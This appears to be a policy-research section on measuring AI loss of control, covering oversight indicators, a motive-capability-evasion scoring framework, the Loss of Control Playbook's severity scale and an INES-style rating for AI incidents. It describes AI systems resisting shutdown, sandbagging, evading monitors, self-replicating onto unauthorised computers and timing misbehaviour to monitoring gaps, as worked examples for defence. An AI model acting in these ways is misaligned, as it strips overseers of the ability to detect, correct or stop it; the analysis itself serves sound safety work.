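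Delegation is the hardest of the five indicators to interpret because the number of decisions delegated doesn't measure their importance. A company can let software sort all its junk mail, which involves millions of decisions, and lose nothing important, while a government might regret delegating one decision a year. Using this indicator therefore requires a list of consequential decisions, and people should agree on it before they know which ones AI will take over. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop calling a decision consequential once they have delegated it.

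These indicators also affect one another. If models stop reasoning in readable text, people may review the same share of actions as before but understand much less of what they see. The time needed to intervene would then rise, because staff would take longer to work out what an agent was trying to do.

### Scoring motive, capability and evasion

The five indicators mostly concern what people can still do. In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measured the models. They borrowed from theories of crime in which harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They therefore gave each model separate scores for misaligned motive ($M$), harm-enabling capability ($C$) and monitoring evasion ($E$), all between 0 and 1, and multiplied them:

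$$\text{score} = M \times C \times E.$$

The overall score is the product of the three factor scores, so a model that scores zero on any factor scores zero overall. A model that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.12.

The three factors divide into 13 aspects, which the researchers measured with 29 tasks. To test self-preservation, for example, they found dilemmas on which a model always gave the same answer, then made that answer threaten the model's survival and counted how often it switched. One sycophancy test measured how soon the model abandoned a correct answer when the user kept objecting. The capability factor included autonomy, cyberattacks and knowledge relevant to weapons. The evasion factor included the model's awareness of its situation, deception, persuasion, sabotage and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

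The researchers then checked whether the scores predicted behaviour in 400 simulated cases. The cases covered 20 scenarios in four areas: systems altering their own training, undermining rival systems, pursuing hidden objectives, and helping each other get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and a separate monitoring model did not detect it.

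Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When Huang and colleagues compared individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the scores accounted for only about a third of the variation. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting which scenarios a model will fail in.

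Scoring the factors separately showed differences that a capability test would miss. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, and the two differed in monitoring evasion. Models generally scored much higher on recognising their situation than on being inclined to act on it, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for sandbagging. Letting some Qwen models reason at length before answering raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%.

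Developers can also use separate scores to see where to intervene. Training one Qwen model on the motives where it scored worst cut its average failure rate from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. When the researchers also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from that model, the rate fell to 22%.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Each scenario was built from the same aspects the researchers had scored, which makes some correlation unsurprising. In one scenario, the model's standing instructions were to keep a hidden copy of malware that the user wanted deleted, so a failure there is at least as much evidence of obedience to a bad instruction as of the model having its own aim.

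The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider below a level that might enable loss of control. The scores look reassuringly low partly because each is a product of fractions, so a model that scored 0.55 on every factor would get only 0.17 overall. The scores are also not probabilities, and without any real losses of control to compare them with, nobody knows whether the danger begins at 0.2 or 0.6.

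The framework is therefore a promising way to compare models, but it covers only half the problem, because a model that scores zero could still be running a ministry whose staff no longer know how to do the work themselves.

### A threshold inside a smooth decline

An indicator can fall steadily while the danger it is meant to track rises abruptly. For example, a company's reviewers might be able to check 100,000 agent actions a day. Its agents take 50,000 actions a day at first, and that number doubles every four months. The reviewers choose actions at random and always recognise a bad one. One agent begins a rogue project that takes 20 actions, and the reviewers will stop it if they check any of those actions. If $s$ is the share of all agent actions they check, the chance that they miss the whole project is about $(1-s)^{20}$.

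| Month | Actions a day | Share reviewed | Chance of missing the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 200,000 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 12 | 400,000 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 800,000 | 12.5% | 7% |
| 20 | 1.6 million | 6.25% | 28% |
| 24 | 3.2 million | 3.1% | 53% |

After a year, reviewers check only a quarter of all actions but still have a good chance of stopping the project. After two years, they will probably miss it. If the company can tolerate a 1% chance of missing such a project, the risk passes that limit in month 13, but a chart of the share of actions reviewed would show nothing unusual that month.

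The chart also shows no change during the first four months, because the share stays at 100% while the reviewers use up their spare time. Spare capacity would be a better early indicator, since it falls from half of their time to none over the same period. Doubling the number of reviewers would delay every later row by only four months.

Real reviewers would do better than this if they concentrated on risky actions, and worse if agents made harmful actions look routine. Software monitors can keep pace because a company can add computing power for monitoring as its agents do more. But if people have to investigate the monitors' alarms, and the alarms also double every four months, people will fall behind on the alarms too.

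### When should people act?

An endpoint such as an escape gives people a clear reason to act. Legislators can attach a reporting deadline to it, and a company can't easily claim it hasn't happened yet. But, as Huang and colleagues point out, people can fully observe a loss of control only after they have failed to contain the system. A gradual loss could take even longer to recognize, because nobody may ever see a single event that qualifies.

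Indicators can give warning much earlier, but people have to decide how low is too low, and different companies could defend quite different limits. The invented company passes its limit in month 13, assuming that a rogue project takes 20 actions and that the company will tolerate a 1% chance of missing it. If a project took only five actions, the company would pass the same limit before month 7.

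Companies could also improve an indicator without improving oversight. A company could immediately restore its share of reviewed actions to 100% by counting a cursory check by a simple software monitor as a review. A developer could train a model to write readable reasoning that has little to do with what the model does. Testing reviewers with planted misbehaviour would make this harder, because checks that missed it would produce a low detection rate.

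The most practical approach is to decide in advance what level of each indicator will trigger action, much as the Institute for Security and Technology does with its warning levels. The invented company could commit to slowing its agents whenever reviewers check less than 30% of actions, a point it would reach about two months before passing its limit. Falling below 30% would be a warning sign rather than a harm.

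An organisation could test for passive loss of control by switching its AI system off for a day and seeing what its staff can still do. A hospital that fails this test no longer has a usable off switch, even if the system has always followed instructions. A whole society can't easily run the same test, because its dependence may lie in what people want as well as in what they can do. Voters might still have the legal power to take decisions back from AI systems long after most of them had stopped wanting to.

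## How have loss-of-control scenarios been placed on a severity scale?

A gradual loss of control is hard to grade because it may never produce an event whose cost anyone can estimate. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) started from scenarios whose costs people can estimate. They plotted 12 of these on a graph of severity against persistence and divided the graph into three degrees of loss of control.

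Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and whatever it has already set off. If a system releases a virus, engineers might shut the system down within an hour, but the resulting pandemic could still last for years. Persistence doesn't include how hard it is to repair the damage. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up.

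The three degrees are:

- Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain;
- Bounded loss of control, which causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost;
- Strict loss of control, which is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the Bounded and Strict degrees. They class the incident in which a coding agent wiped a database as only a Deviation, so it falls outside the term. They accept that a literal reading of the European Code would include the incident, but doubt that the drafters intended this.

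### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained, through a story or a detailed argument, how an AI system could cause some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which came from the Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the U.S. Senate bill. Only 12 of these described an outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its cost.

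Stix and colleagues used existing estimates for similar disasters for half of these scenarios and made rough calculations for the rest. In one scenario, by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, AI systems that manage power grids impose longer and longer blackouts. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. That is 82 million to 246 million megawatt-hours, which they valued at $10,000 to $15,000 each. This gives a cost of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, and they used the midpoint.

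The table lists all 12 scenarios, with the score that the Playbook's formula gives each cost.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals from financial systems | "Billions of dollars" in the original story | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | A year's medical costs if 1% more American adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.32 billion | 66 |
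| AI grid managers impose blackouts | Value of the missing electricity | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed forces draw the United States and China into conflict | Trade disruption from a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security system locks out its administrators and paralyses hospitals and ports | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | The economic cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
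| People have to shut down an automated production network | The first three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25% to 35% of humanity, at $50,000 each | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

In one of the extinction scenarios, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI system releases biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. In another, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, humanity dies out before it can coordinate a defence. The other two, by Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith, are mainly about humanity permanently losing power, with extinction as one way that could happen. Stix and colleagues considered disempowerment too uncertain to include, so they costed these two scenarios as extinction. They acknowledge that their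 method may unfairly favour extinction because its cost is unusually easy to estimate.

All 12 scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, the upper limit of Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events, or for anything that had happened by late 2025. The evidence for this is thin, because half of the scenarios come from two works, and people who write about the future of AI have little reason to describe a $50,000 mishap in detail. The Senate bill's definition, one of the four used as a filter, would include such a mishap. The cost filter also removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, and it is unknown where those would have fallen on the graph.

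### From dollars to points

The costs differ so much that an ordinary scale would squash most of the scenarios into one corner. Stix and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase in cost adds the same number of points:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}.$$

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the cost in dollars, divided by about 14.74 (the logarithm of $550 trillion) and multiplied by 100, so a tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. A cost of $1.4 billion, whose logarithm is 9.15, scores 62. A cost of $30 billion scores 71, and $1 trillion scores 81.

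These scores are easy to misread because they aren't proportional to damage. An event that scores 81 does about 700 times as much damage as one that scores 62. Human extinction scores 100, and an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 without permission scores 10.

The scale also makes rough guesses look precise. The estimate for the security system that locks out its administrators runs from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, a twentyfold range, but the score rises only from 82 to 91. The Playbook is also inconsistent about its cheapest scenario. A footnote gives the lowest cost on the graph as $30 billion, but the appendix includes the $3 billion theft and the $6.32 billion email assistant. If the appendix is right, the theft scores only two points above the limit of Deviation, leaving hardly any gap between the two degrees.

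The $1.4 billion limit comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the U.S. Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the incidents that most threatened the country. The assessment counted a hurricane, an earthquake or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if it caused $100 million in direct losses, but a cyberattack on data only if it cost $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion figure, the highest of the economic thresholds, and adjusted it for inflation.

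The lower threshold arguably suits an AI system that shuts down a power grid. Adjusted in the same way, it would be about $140 million, which scores 55. Under this threshold, a $500 million blackout would be classed as Bounded loss of control instead of a Deviation. Borrowing the figure is reasonable, but it does not come from research on AI.

Above that limit, the Bounded degree covers costs that differ by a factor of almost 400,000. It includes both a $3 billion theft and a virus that kills around a third of humanity. Stix and colleagues expect later researchers to divide this degree further.

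### One estimate for two axes

The scenarios contained too little detail for Stix and colleagues to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information.

They argue that the two measures are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, and cite research showing that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than shorter ones. That research compares events of the same kind, so it doesn't show that a long but minor disruption costs more than a short war.

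Suppose an AI trading system destroys $1 trillion in an afternoon, and its owners then switch it off for good. It scores 81 for both severity and persistence, although it was easy to stop. Another system costs $1 million a year and nobody can ever stop it. After a century it has cost $100 million, so it scores 54 on both axes. The graph would show the unstoppable system as less persistent than the one that lasted an afternoon, and would class it as a Deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain.

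The email assistant scenario has a similar problem. Its $6.32 billion cost covers a single year, but in the original story it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern. Five years of harm would cost about $32 billion and raise the score from 66 to 71. A scorer has to decide how long the harm lasts before calculating its cost, but duration is part of what the persistence axis was meant to measure.

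### What does extinction cost?

The price of extinction is an average of two figures. The American judge Richard Posner calculated the first, $600 trillion, in 2004 by valuing each life at $50,000. The second, $487 trillion, is an estimate of all the wealth in the world, on the reasoning that it would be lost if everyone died.

Neither figure measures how bad extinction would be. At $50,000 per life, the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would cost $400 trillion, about a quarter less than the Playbook's average. American regulators often value a life at around $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. At $10 million per life, a disaster that killed 55 million people would cost $550 trillion and score 100, while extinction would score 115.

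The $550 trillion mark is best understood as a convention that fixes the top of the scale, and Stix and colleagues call the boundary illustrative. It becomes dangerous only if someone treats it as the actual cost of extinction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would then count as an expected loss of $550 billion, and spending $1 trillion to remove that chance would look like a waste of money.

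A dollar estimate based on lives and wealth also leaves out part of what the Strict degree is supposed to cover. Stix and colleagues take the boundary of that degree from the idea of existential catastrophe. People could survive such a catastrophe, and even be rich, while AI systems permanently decided everything that mattered, so the dollar cost might be close to zero.

### When nothing has been lost yet

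The verbal definition of a Deviation and its dollar limit give different answers for an escaped copy that sits idle on an unknown server. The copy has cost nothing, so it falls within the dollar limit, but it doesn't fit the definition because a copy that nobody can find is not easy to contain. Strictly, it also has no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If cleaning up costs a dollar, it scores 0.

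Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which people may already be heading for a Bounded or Strict loss before any damage appears. They also think some Deviations may be early warnings. A scorer could try to account for this by entering expected future damage instead of the damage so far, but that requires estimating how likely each outcome is, which Stix and colleagues chose not to do.

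They also describe economic impact as the most tractable measure, though not necessarily the best, and suggest two alternatives. A health measure could score each affected person between 0 and 1 by how badly their health suffered, then add up the scores. A wellbeing measure would be based on how people's lives go overall. Either would need much more research before anyone could apply it to AI.

These measures would fit the Playbook's definition of severity better than dollars do. A blackout may hurt as many people in a poor country as in a rich one but cost much less. A health measure would also avoid putting a price on life. But the idle copy would still score zero, and persistence would still need its own measure.

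Apollo's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls the degrees "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and presents them as a vocabulary for policymakers. Lawmakers could attach different duties to each degree to avoid overreacting to small failures or underpreparing for serious crises. This use is sensible, and it depends much more on the verbal definitions than on the scores.

### Later uses and rival scales

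*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, by Apollo researchers Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), proposes a way to decide which kinds of access and permission to restrict when defence and intelligence agencies use AI. That year, Apollo Research also mapped how a misaligned system might escape control while doing AI research.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) used the three degrees in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders could detect uncontrolled AI systems from publicly available information. They expect that detecting the most severe cases will probably require industry data, such as records of computing use. Unlike Stix and colleagues, they treat loss of control as a spectrum that starts with minor failures, such as a chatbot getting around a restriction. They also add a time dimension, which distinguishes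 a single event from a slow erosion of human influence. This dimension differs from persistence, because control can erode slowly and still be easy to restore.

Bollinger and colleagues compare the degrees with the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels, which run from 0 to 5 and track signs of danger instead of damage. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control, even in research. Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown, so the world seems to have moved past Level 0 without a disaster.

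Gruetzemacher, who builds on the Playbook's taxonomy, grades an incident by the response it merits. People can contain a Class 0 incident without significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, for example by isolating a single data centre. A Class 1 incident merits those restrictions, such as shutting down parts of the internet or whole groups of data centres. A Class 2 incident merits an emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as electricity, even though the shutdown could harm billions of people.

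This can reverse the Playbook's ranking. The email assistant costs twice as much as the theft, but its makers could probably withdraw it, which would put it in Class 0. Stopping an AI thief that has copied itself into many computer systems might require network restrictions, which would put it in Class 1.

Gruetzemacher also uses two axes that can vary independently. For a system that deliberately resists control, the axes are its strategic capability and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure.

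| | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of self-replicating agents, unsophisticated individually but hard to eradicate |
| More capable | A newly escaped system that has no backup infrastructure yet | A rogue AI that has prepared for countermeasures |

The scale includes a newly escaped system even before it has done any damage, and Gruetzemacher considers that stage urgent because people still have a chance to stop it. For accidents without an adversary, he replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly the systems involved depend on one another. This distinguishes a fast chain reaction between AI systems from a slow growth in dependence.

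Placing an incident in one of his classes means deciding which response it merits, which already requires judging how severe it is. Measuring harm in dollars avoids this weakness. He gives no figures for the boundaries between classes and describes them as grey. He also writes that incidents in every class can be extremely costly to recover from, yet Class 0 includes incidents that developers can trivially stop without outside help.

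*The Missing Boundary* (2026) avoids grading altogether. It defines loss of control as an unauthorised action that changes something outside the AI system. If $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ is the set of actions its operator has authorised, control is lost when

$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset,$$

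where $\Delta$ is the observable change that results, provided that no safeguard interrupts it. An attempt that a safeguard blocks doesn't count, and neither does a stated intention to misbehave.

On this definition, the idle copy counts from the moment it reaches an unauthorised server, however much or little harm it does. Investigators can apply the definition by checking records, without working out what the system intended. But an unauthorised purchase of eggs counts as much as an unauthorised release of a virus, so the definition can identify which events belong on a severity scale but can't rank them. It also misses passive loss of control, in which the operator may have authorised everything the system does.

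## Can the nuclear event scale serve as a template?

The dollar scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives no score to an escaped AI copy that has caused no financial loss. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with equipment failures that hurt nobody. If they had rated these failures only by their consequences, nearly all would have scored zero, and the public couldn't have told a trivial fault from a near-accident. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has the same limitation for AI incidents. In 1990, experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed a scale that also grades events by what could have happened.

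### Levels and criteria

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009) calls Levels 1 to 3 "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 "accidents". The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below it.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
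| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One person dies from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | A fire cuts off all of a station's electricity, but staff keep the reactor cool |
| 2 | Incident | Two of four emergency generators fail to connect |
| 1 | Anomaly | Workers break a plant's technical rules, but enough backup equipment still works |
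| 0 | Below scale | Cooling valves close unexpectedly and staff reopen them |

Raters judge an event by three criteria and use the highest result:

- People and the environment: raters consider the radiation doses people received or, for accidents, how much radioactive material escaped. They use the amount released because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a terrible accident.
- Barriers and controls at the facility: this criterion covers serious failures that stay inside, such as a reactor core that melts while the containment building holds the radioactive material.
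- Defence in depth: this covers events in which some safeguards failed and others prevented any harm. In Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?*, Cynthia Jones of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares such an event to a car accident that breaks a turn signal. The driver can still use the car but has lost one of its defences.

The IAEA tells raters to ignore the size of the emergency response, because authorities sometimes take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. An AI scale modelled on INES would therefore avoid the circularity of Gruetzemacher's classes, which depend on the response an incident merits.

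### How to rate an event that harmed nobody

The procedure below applies to reactors that are shut down, research reactors and many other nuclear facilities. Raters start with the worst accident that could have followed if every relevant safeguard had failed. They base this on the type of work in progress rather than the particular event, and include anything physically possible. A small research reactor holds too little radioactive material for any accident to exceed Level 4, but an accident at a power reactor could exceed it even when the reactor is shut down.

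Raters then count the independent safety layers that were still working. A layer can be a piece of equipment or a reliable procedure, and the IAEA expects it to fail roughly once in every 100 times it is needed. Two cooling pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers unless both depend on a single power supply with no backup. An alarm counts only if somebody can and will respond to it quickly enough.

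This table from the manual combines the two judgements into a basic rating:

| Safety layers remaining | Worst case is Level 5, 6 or 7 | Worst case is Level 3 or 4 | Worst case is Level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

There are exceptions. If the only remaining layer is exceptionally reliable, such as a reactor's pressure vessel, the basic rating is normally 0. It is also 0 if engineers expect that kind of fault during a plant's lifetime and the safety systems dealt with it as planned.

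Finally, raters can add one level if a single cause could have disabled several layers, if procedures were inadequate, or if the event revealed a careless attitude to safety. They can't go above the highest rating in the relevant column, and they may use that rating only if one more failure would have caused an accident.

Failures of defence in depth cannot score above 3. Even a failure that almost caused another Chernobyl ranks one level below an accident that kills one person. The cap keeps near misses from outranking accidents that killed people.

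### Two generators out of four

One of the manual's worked examples is a near miss at a running power reactor. For running reactors, raters use a variant of the procedure that also considers whether anything actually challenged the safety systems and how common such a challenge is.

An electrical fault during a test disconnected the reactor from the grid and raised the voltage in part of the plant to about 120% of normal. The high voltage tripped two of the four backup power supplies, so two of the four emergency diesel generators couldn't connect. Staff had difficulty supervising the plant because the control room had lost many readings. But the reactor shut down as designed, and the two working emergency cooling systems had more than enough capacity. About 20 minutes after the fault, staff restored power to the affected equipment by hand.

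The event had no consequences for people or the environment. Its basic rating was Level 1, because all the cooling systems were available once staff had switched the power manually. The raters raised this to Level 2 because the high voltage could easily have disabled all four backup supplies. As a check, they also rated a hypothetical case in which all four had failed and staff had about 40 minutes to find a way to connect the generators by hand. That case rated only Level 1, so the final rating remained at Level 2.

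### Five layers for AI

An AI version could keep all three criteria. The first would cover damage to people, property and institutions. The second would cover serious failures inside a company, such as a rogue deployment that takes over much of the company's network but can't get out. The third, defence in depth, would need a defined set of layers, and the table lists five possible ones.

| Layer | What it should do | When raters should count it |
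|---|---|---|
| Model training | Make the system unlikely to exceed its task | If tests show that it rarely fails, even on hard tasks |
| Containment | Limit what the system can reach | If the system can't change the limits |
| Monitoring | Detect unauthorised activity | If somebody can act on the alarm |
| Human interruption | Stop the system | If people can stop every copy before serious harm occurs |
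| Outside detection | Alert somebody outside the company | If that person or organisation can also cut the system off |

Most of these resemble measures that three American agencies recommended in October 2026 to organisations working with advanced AI. According to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the agencies' ten practices include layered protection, limited privileges, constant monitoring of agents and isolation of affected systems. Outside detection has a nuclear precedent in Chernobyl. Mehr News' *جهان برای «چرنوبیل هوش مصنوعی» آماده است؟* reports that the first signs of the disaster came from radiation detectors at a nuclear plant in Sweden, while the Soviet government was playing it down.

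Under the IAEA's rules, the five layers count as at most four, because monitoring and human interruption work only together. Training may not count yet either. In AISI tests in July, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The IAEA expects 1% of a safety layer. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure isn't a failure rate for commercial products, but it gives no reason to treat training as dependable.

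### Rating 300 unauthorised copies

Suppose a company leaves 40 AI agents running overnight to make one of its programs faster. To finish sooner, the agents start 300 copies of themselves on idle computers they have no permission to use. Monitoring software flags the first copies within a minute. The company's rules require somebody to be on duty, but nobody is, and nine hours pass before anyone reads the alert. An engineer then stops every copy in five minutes. The copies never leave the company's network. The company rents its computers from a cloud provider, which watches for unusual traffic and could have cut the company off.

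| Step | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | The company lost a little computing time | 0 |
| Barriers and controls | The copies reached idle computers but no sensitive systems | 0 |
| Worst case | With no safeguards, agents this capable could cause a major disaster | Levels 5 to 7 |
| Model training | The agents exceeded their task | No layer |
| Containment | Internal permissions failed, but the boundary around the network held | 1 layer |
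| Monitoring and interruption | The alert worked, but nobody acted on it for nine hours | No layer |
| Outside detection | The provider was watching and could have acted | 1 layer |
| Basic rating | Two layers remained, with a worst case of Levels 5 to 7 | 2 |
| Additional factors | The company broke its staffing rule, but one more failure would not have caused an accident | No change |
| Final rating | The highest result under the three criteria | Level 2 |

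Raters could make several of these judgements differently. A rater who thought the agents could cause only a local accident would use the middle column and get Level 1. One who doubted that the provider would have noticed anything would count only one layer and get Level 3. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below it, these two ratings differ by a factor of 100, even though both raters accept the same facts.

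A disagreement of that size would make the rating a poor basis for comparing incidents at different companies. But the table of judgements would still be useful, because anyone who disputed the rating could see which line they disagreed with. Raters could also settle some of these judgements before any incident, for example by testing whether the provider notices unusual traffic.

### What if the layers fail together?

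Suppose both the network boundary and the provider's ability to cut the company off depended on the same administrator's account. Anyone who took over the account could have removed both layers. Raters should count them as one layer, which raises the rating to Level 3. They couldn't add another level for the shared cause, even if the cap allowed it, because counting the two layers as one already accounts for that cause.

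Shared causes matter because they can cancel most of the benefit of having several layers. Let $p$ be the chance that each layer fails independently when people need it, $n$ the number of layers, and $c$ the chance that a shared cause disables all of them. The chance that every layer fails is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n.$$

If each layer's failure probability $p$ is 1% and there is no shared cause, two layers fail together once in 10,000 times and three fail together once in a million. If a shared cause also disables all of them once in 1,000 times, the chance that every layer fails is about one in 900 with two layers and one in 1,000 with three. The third layer barely reduces this chance, but the event would still get a lower rating under the INES table because of it.

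AI layers can fail for many of the same reasons. A company might use the same model as both agent and monitor, so that a trick that fools one also fools the other. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that a United Nations scientific panel concluded that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response at once. If those were four independent layers that each failed once in 100 times, all four would fail together once in 100 million. The failures may have had a common cause, or each layer may have been far weaker than a nuclear one. Either way, raters shouldn't give AI layers the credit that nuclear layers get.

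### Is there a known worst case?

Someone rating a nuclear event can estimate the worst case from how much radioactive material the facility holds and how it might spread. AI systems have no comparable quantity to measure. The damage an AI system could do depends on its abilities, what it can connect to, and how people respond. Experts disagree about whether the worst case includes human extinction.

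The INES table makes this dispute less of a problem because its highest column covers Levels 5 to 7. Raters need to agree only that a major accident was possible, not on how much worse it could have been. They would still disagree about systems near the boundary between columns, such as the 40 agents.

A regulator could avoid arguing about this after every incident by assigning each capability tier to a column in advance. For instance, a model at OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity might always go in the highest column. This would make ratings more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since nobody has shown how much harm models in each tier could cause.

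### A system that waits for a gap

A scheming AI system might wait to misbehave until its monitor is offline, whereas a pump's failure isn't deliberately timed to coincide with its backup's. If the monitor is off 1% of the time and an agent misbehaves at random times, about 1% of its misbehavior will happen while the monitor is off. But an agent that can tell when the monitor is off could misbehave only then, and the monitor would never catch it.

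The IAEA lets nuclear raters consider a lower rating if a safety layer was out of action only briefly, such as for a couple of hours when staff test it every month. That makes sense when faults occur at random, because a fault is unlikely to happen in those two hours. The same allowance would be dangerous for AI. If a system can choose when to act, it could act during the gap, so raters shouldn't lower the rating just because the gap was short.

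An AI system that works against its safeguards also falls partly outside what INES covers. The IAEA excludes security-related events and malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation. Because a reactor can't act deliberately, INES doesn't need to cover deliberate acts by the system itself. An AI scale that excluded such acts would miss the cases that most worry safety researchers.

One possible remedy is to count only the safeguards that a system had no means of influencing, if investigators find that it tried to defeat any of them. In the case of the 300 copies, investigators would have to find out whether the agents knew that nobody was on duty. If the agents chose that night for this reason, investigators would count the network boundary only if the agents couldn't have changed it. The nuclear procedure transfers best to agents that overreach while trying to finish a task, and least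 well to systems that plan around their overseers.

### Critics of the nuclear scale

Even in the nuclear industry, ratings can be late or disputed. Japanese authorities rated the Fukushima accident at Level 5 in March 2011 and raised it to Level 7 in April, when they combined the accidents at three reactors into a single event. The IAEA encourages early, provisional ratings, so a revision doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. But the change depended partly on what counted as one event, and people rating AI incidents would often face the same question. They could treat the 300 copies as one incident or as 300, and counting them separately might make each incident look trivial.

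*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study by Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, compared INES levels with the damage from nuclear accidents. To match the overall pattern, Fukushima would have needed a score of 10.6, and some Level 3 events should have been Level 2. The scale stops at 7, so a disaster many times worse than Fukushima would get the same rating.

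Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, objects that Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at Level 7, although he considers Chernobyl clearly more severe. In 2011 he proposed an open-ended alternative, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which works much like earthquake magnitude. If $R$ is the radioactivity released into the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent, the magnitude is

$$M = \log_{10}(20R).$$

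Chernobyl scores 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5, a roughly threefold difference in the amount released. Three Mile Island scores 7.9, although it is only Level 5 on INES. Smythe believes American authorities suppressed evidence of how serious it was, but he also points out that a large release needn't have large effects, just as a strong earthquake far from any town may do little damage.

INES combines size and effects in one number. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* gives Level 5 to both the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, that killed four people. An AI scale could show such differences by publishing the results for all three criteria alongside the highest one.

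Smythe's own scale would be a worse model for AI than INES. It depends on measuring a physical quantity, and loss of control has no equivalent of a radioactive release. It also omits near misses, because an event that releases nothing has no magnitude, and the main reason to borrow from INES is that it covers them. The scale's lack of an upper limit might be worth adopting for AI disasters that do measurable damage, since a cap at 7 would put a week-long financial blackout and human extinction much closer together than they should be.

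The IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety of different facilities or countries, which report minor events differently and have too few serious events for meaningful statistics. AI companies differ at least as much in how hard they look for incidents, so a similar scale could mislead if used to compare their safety.

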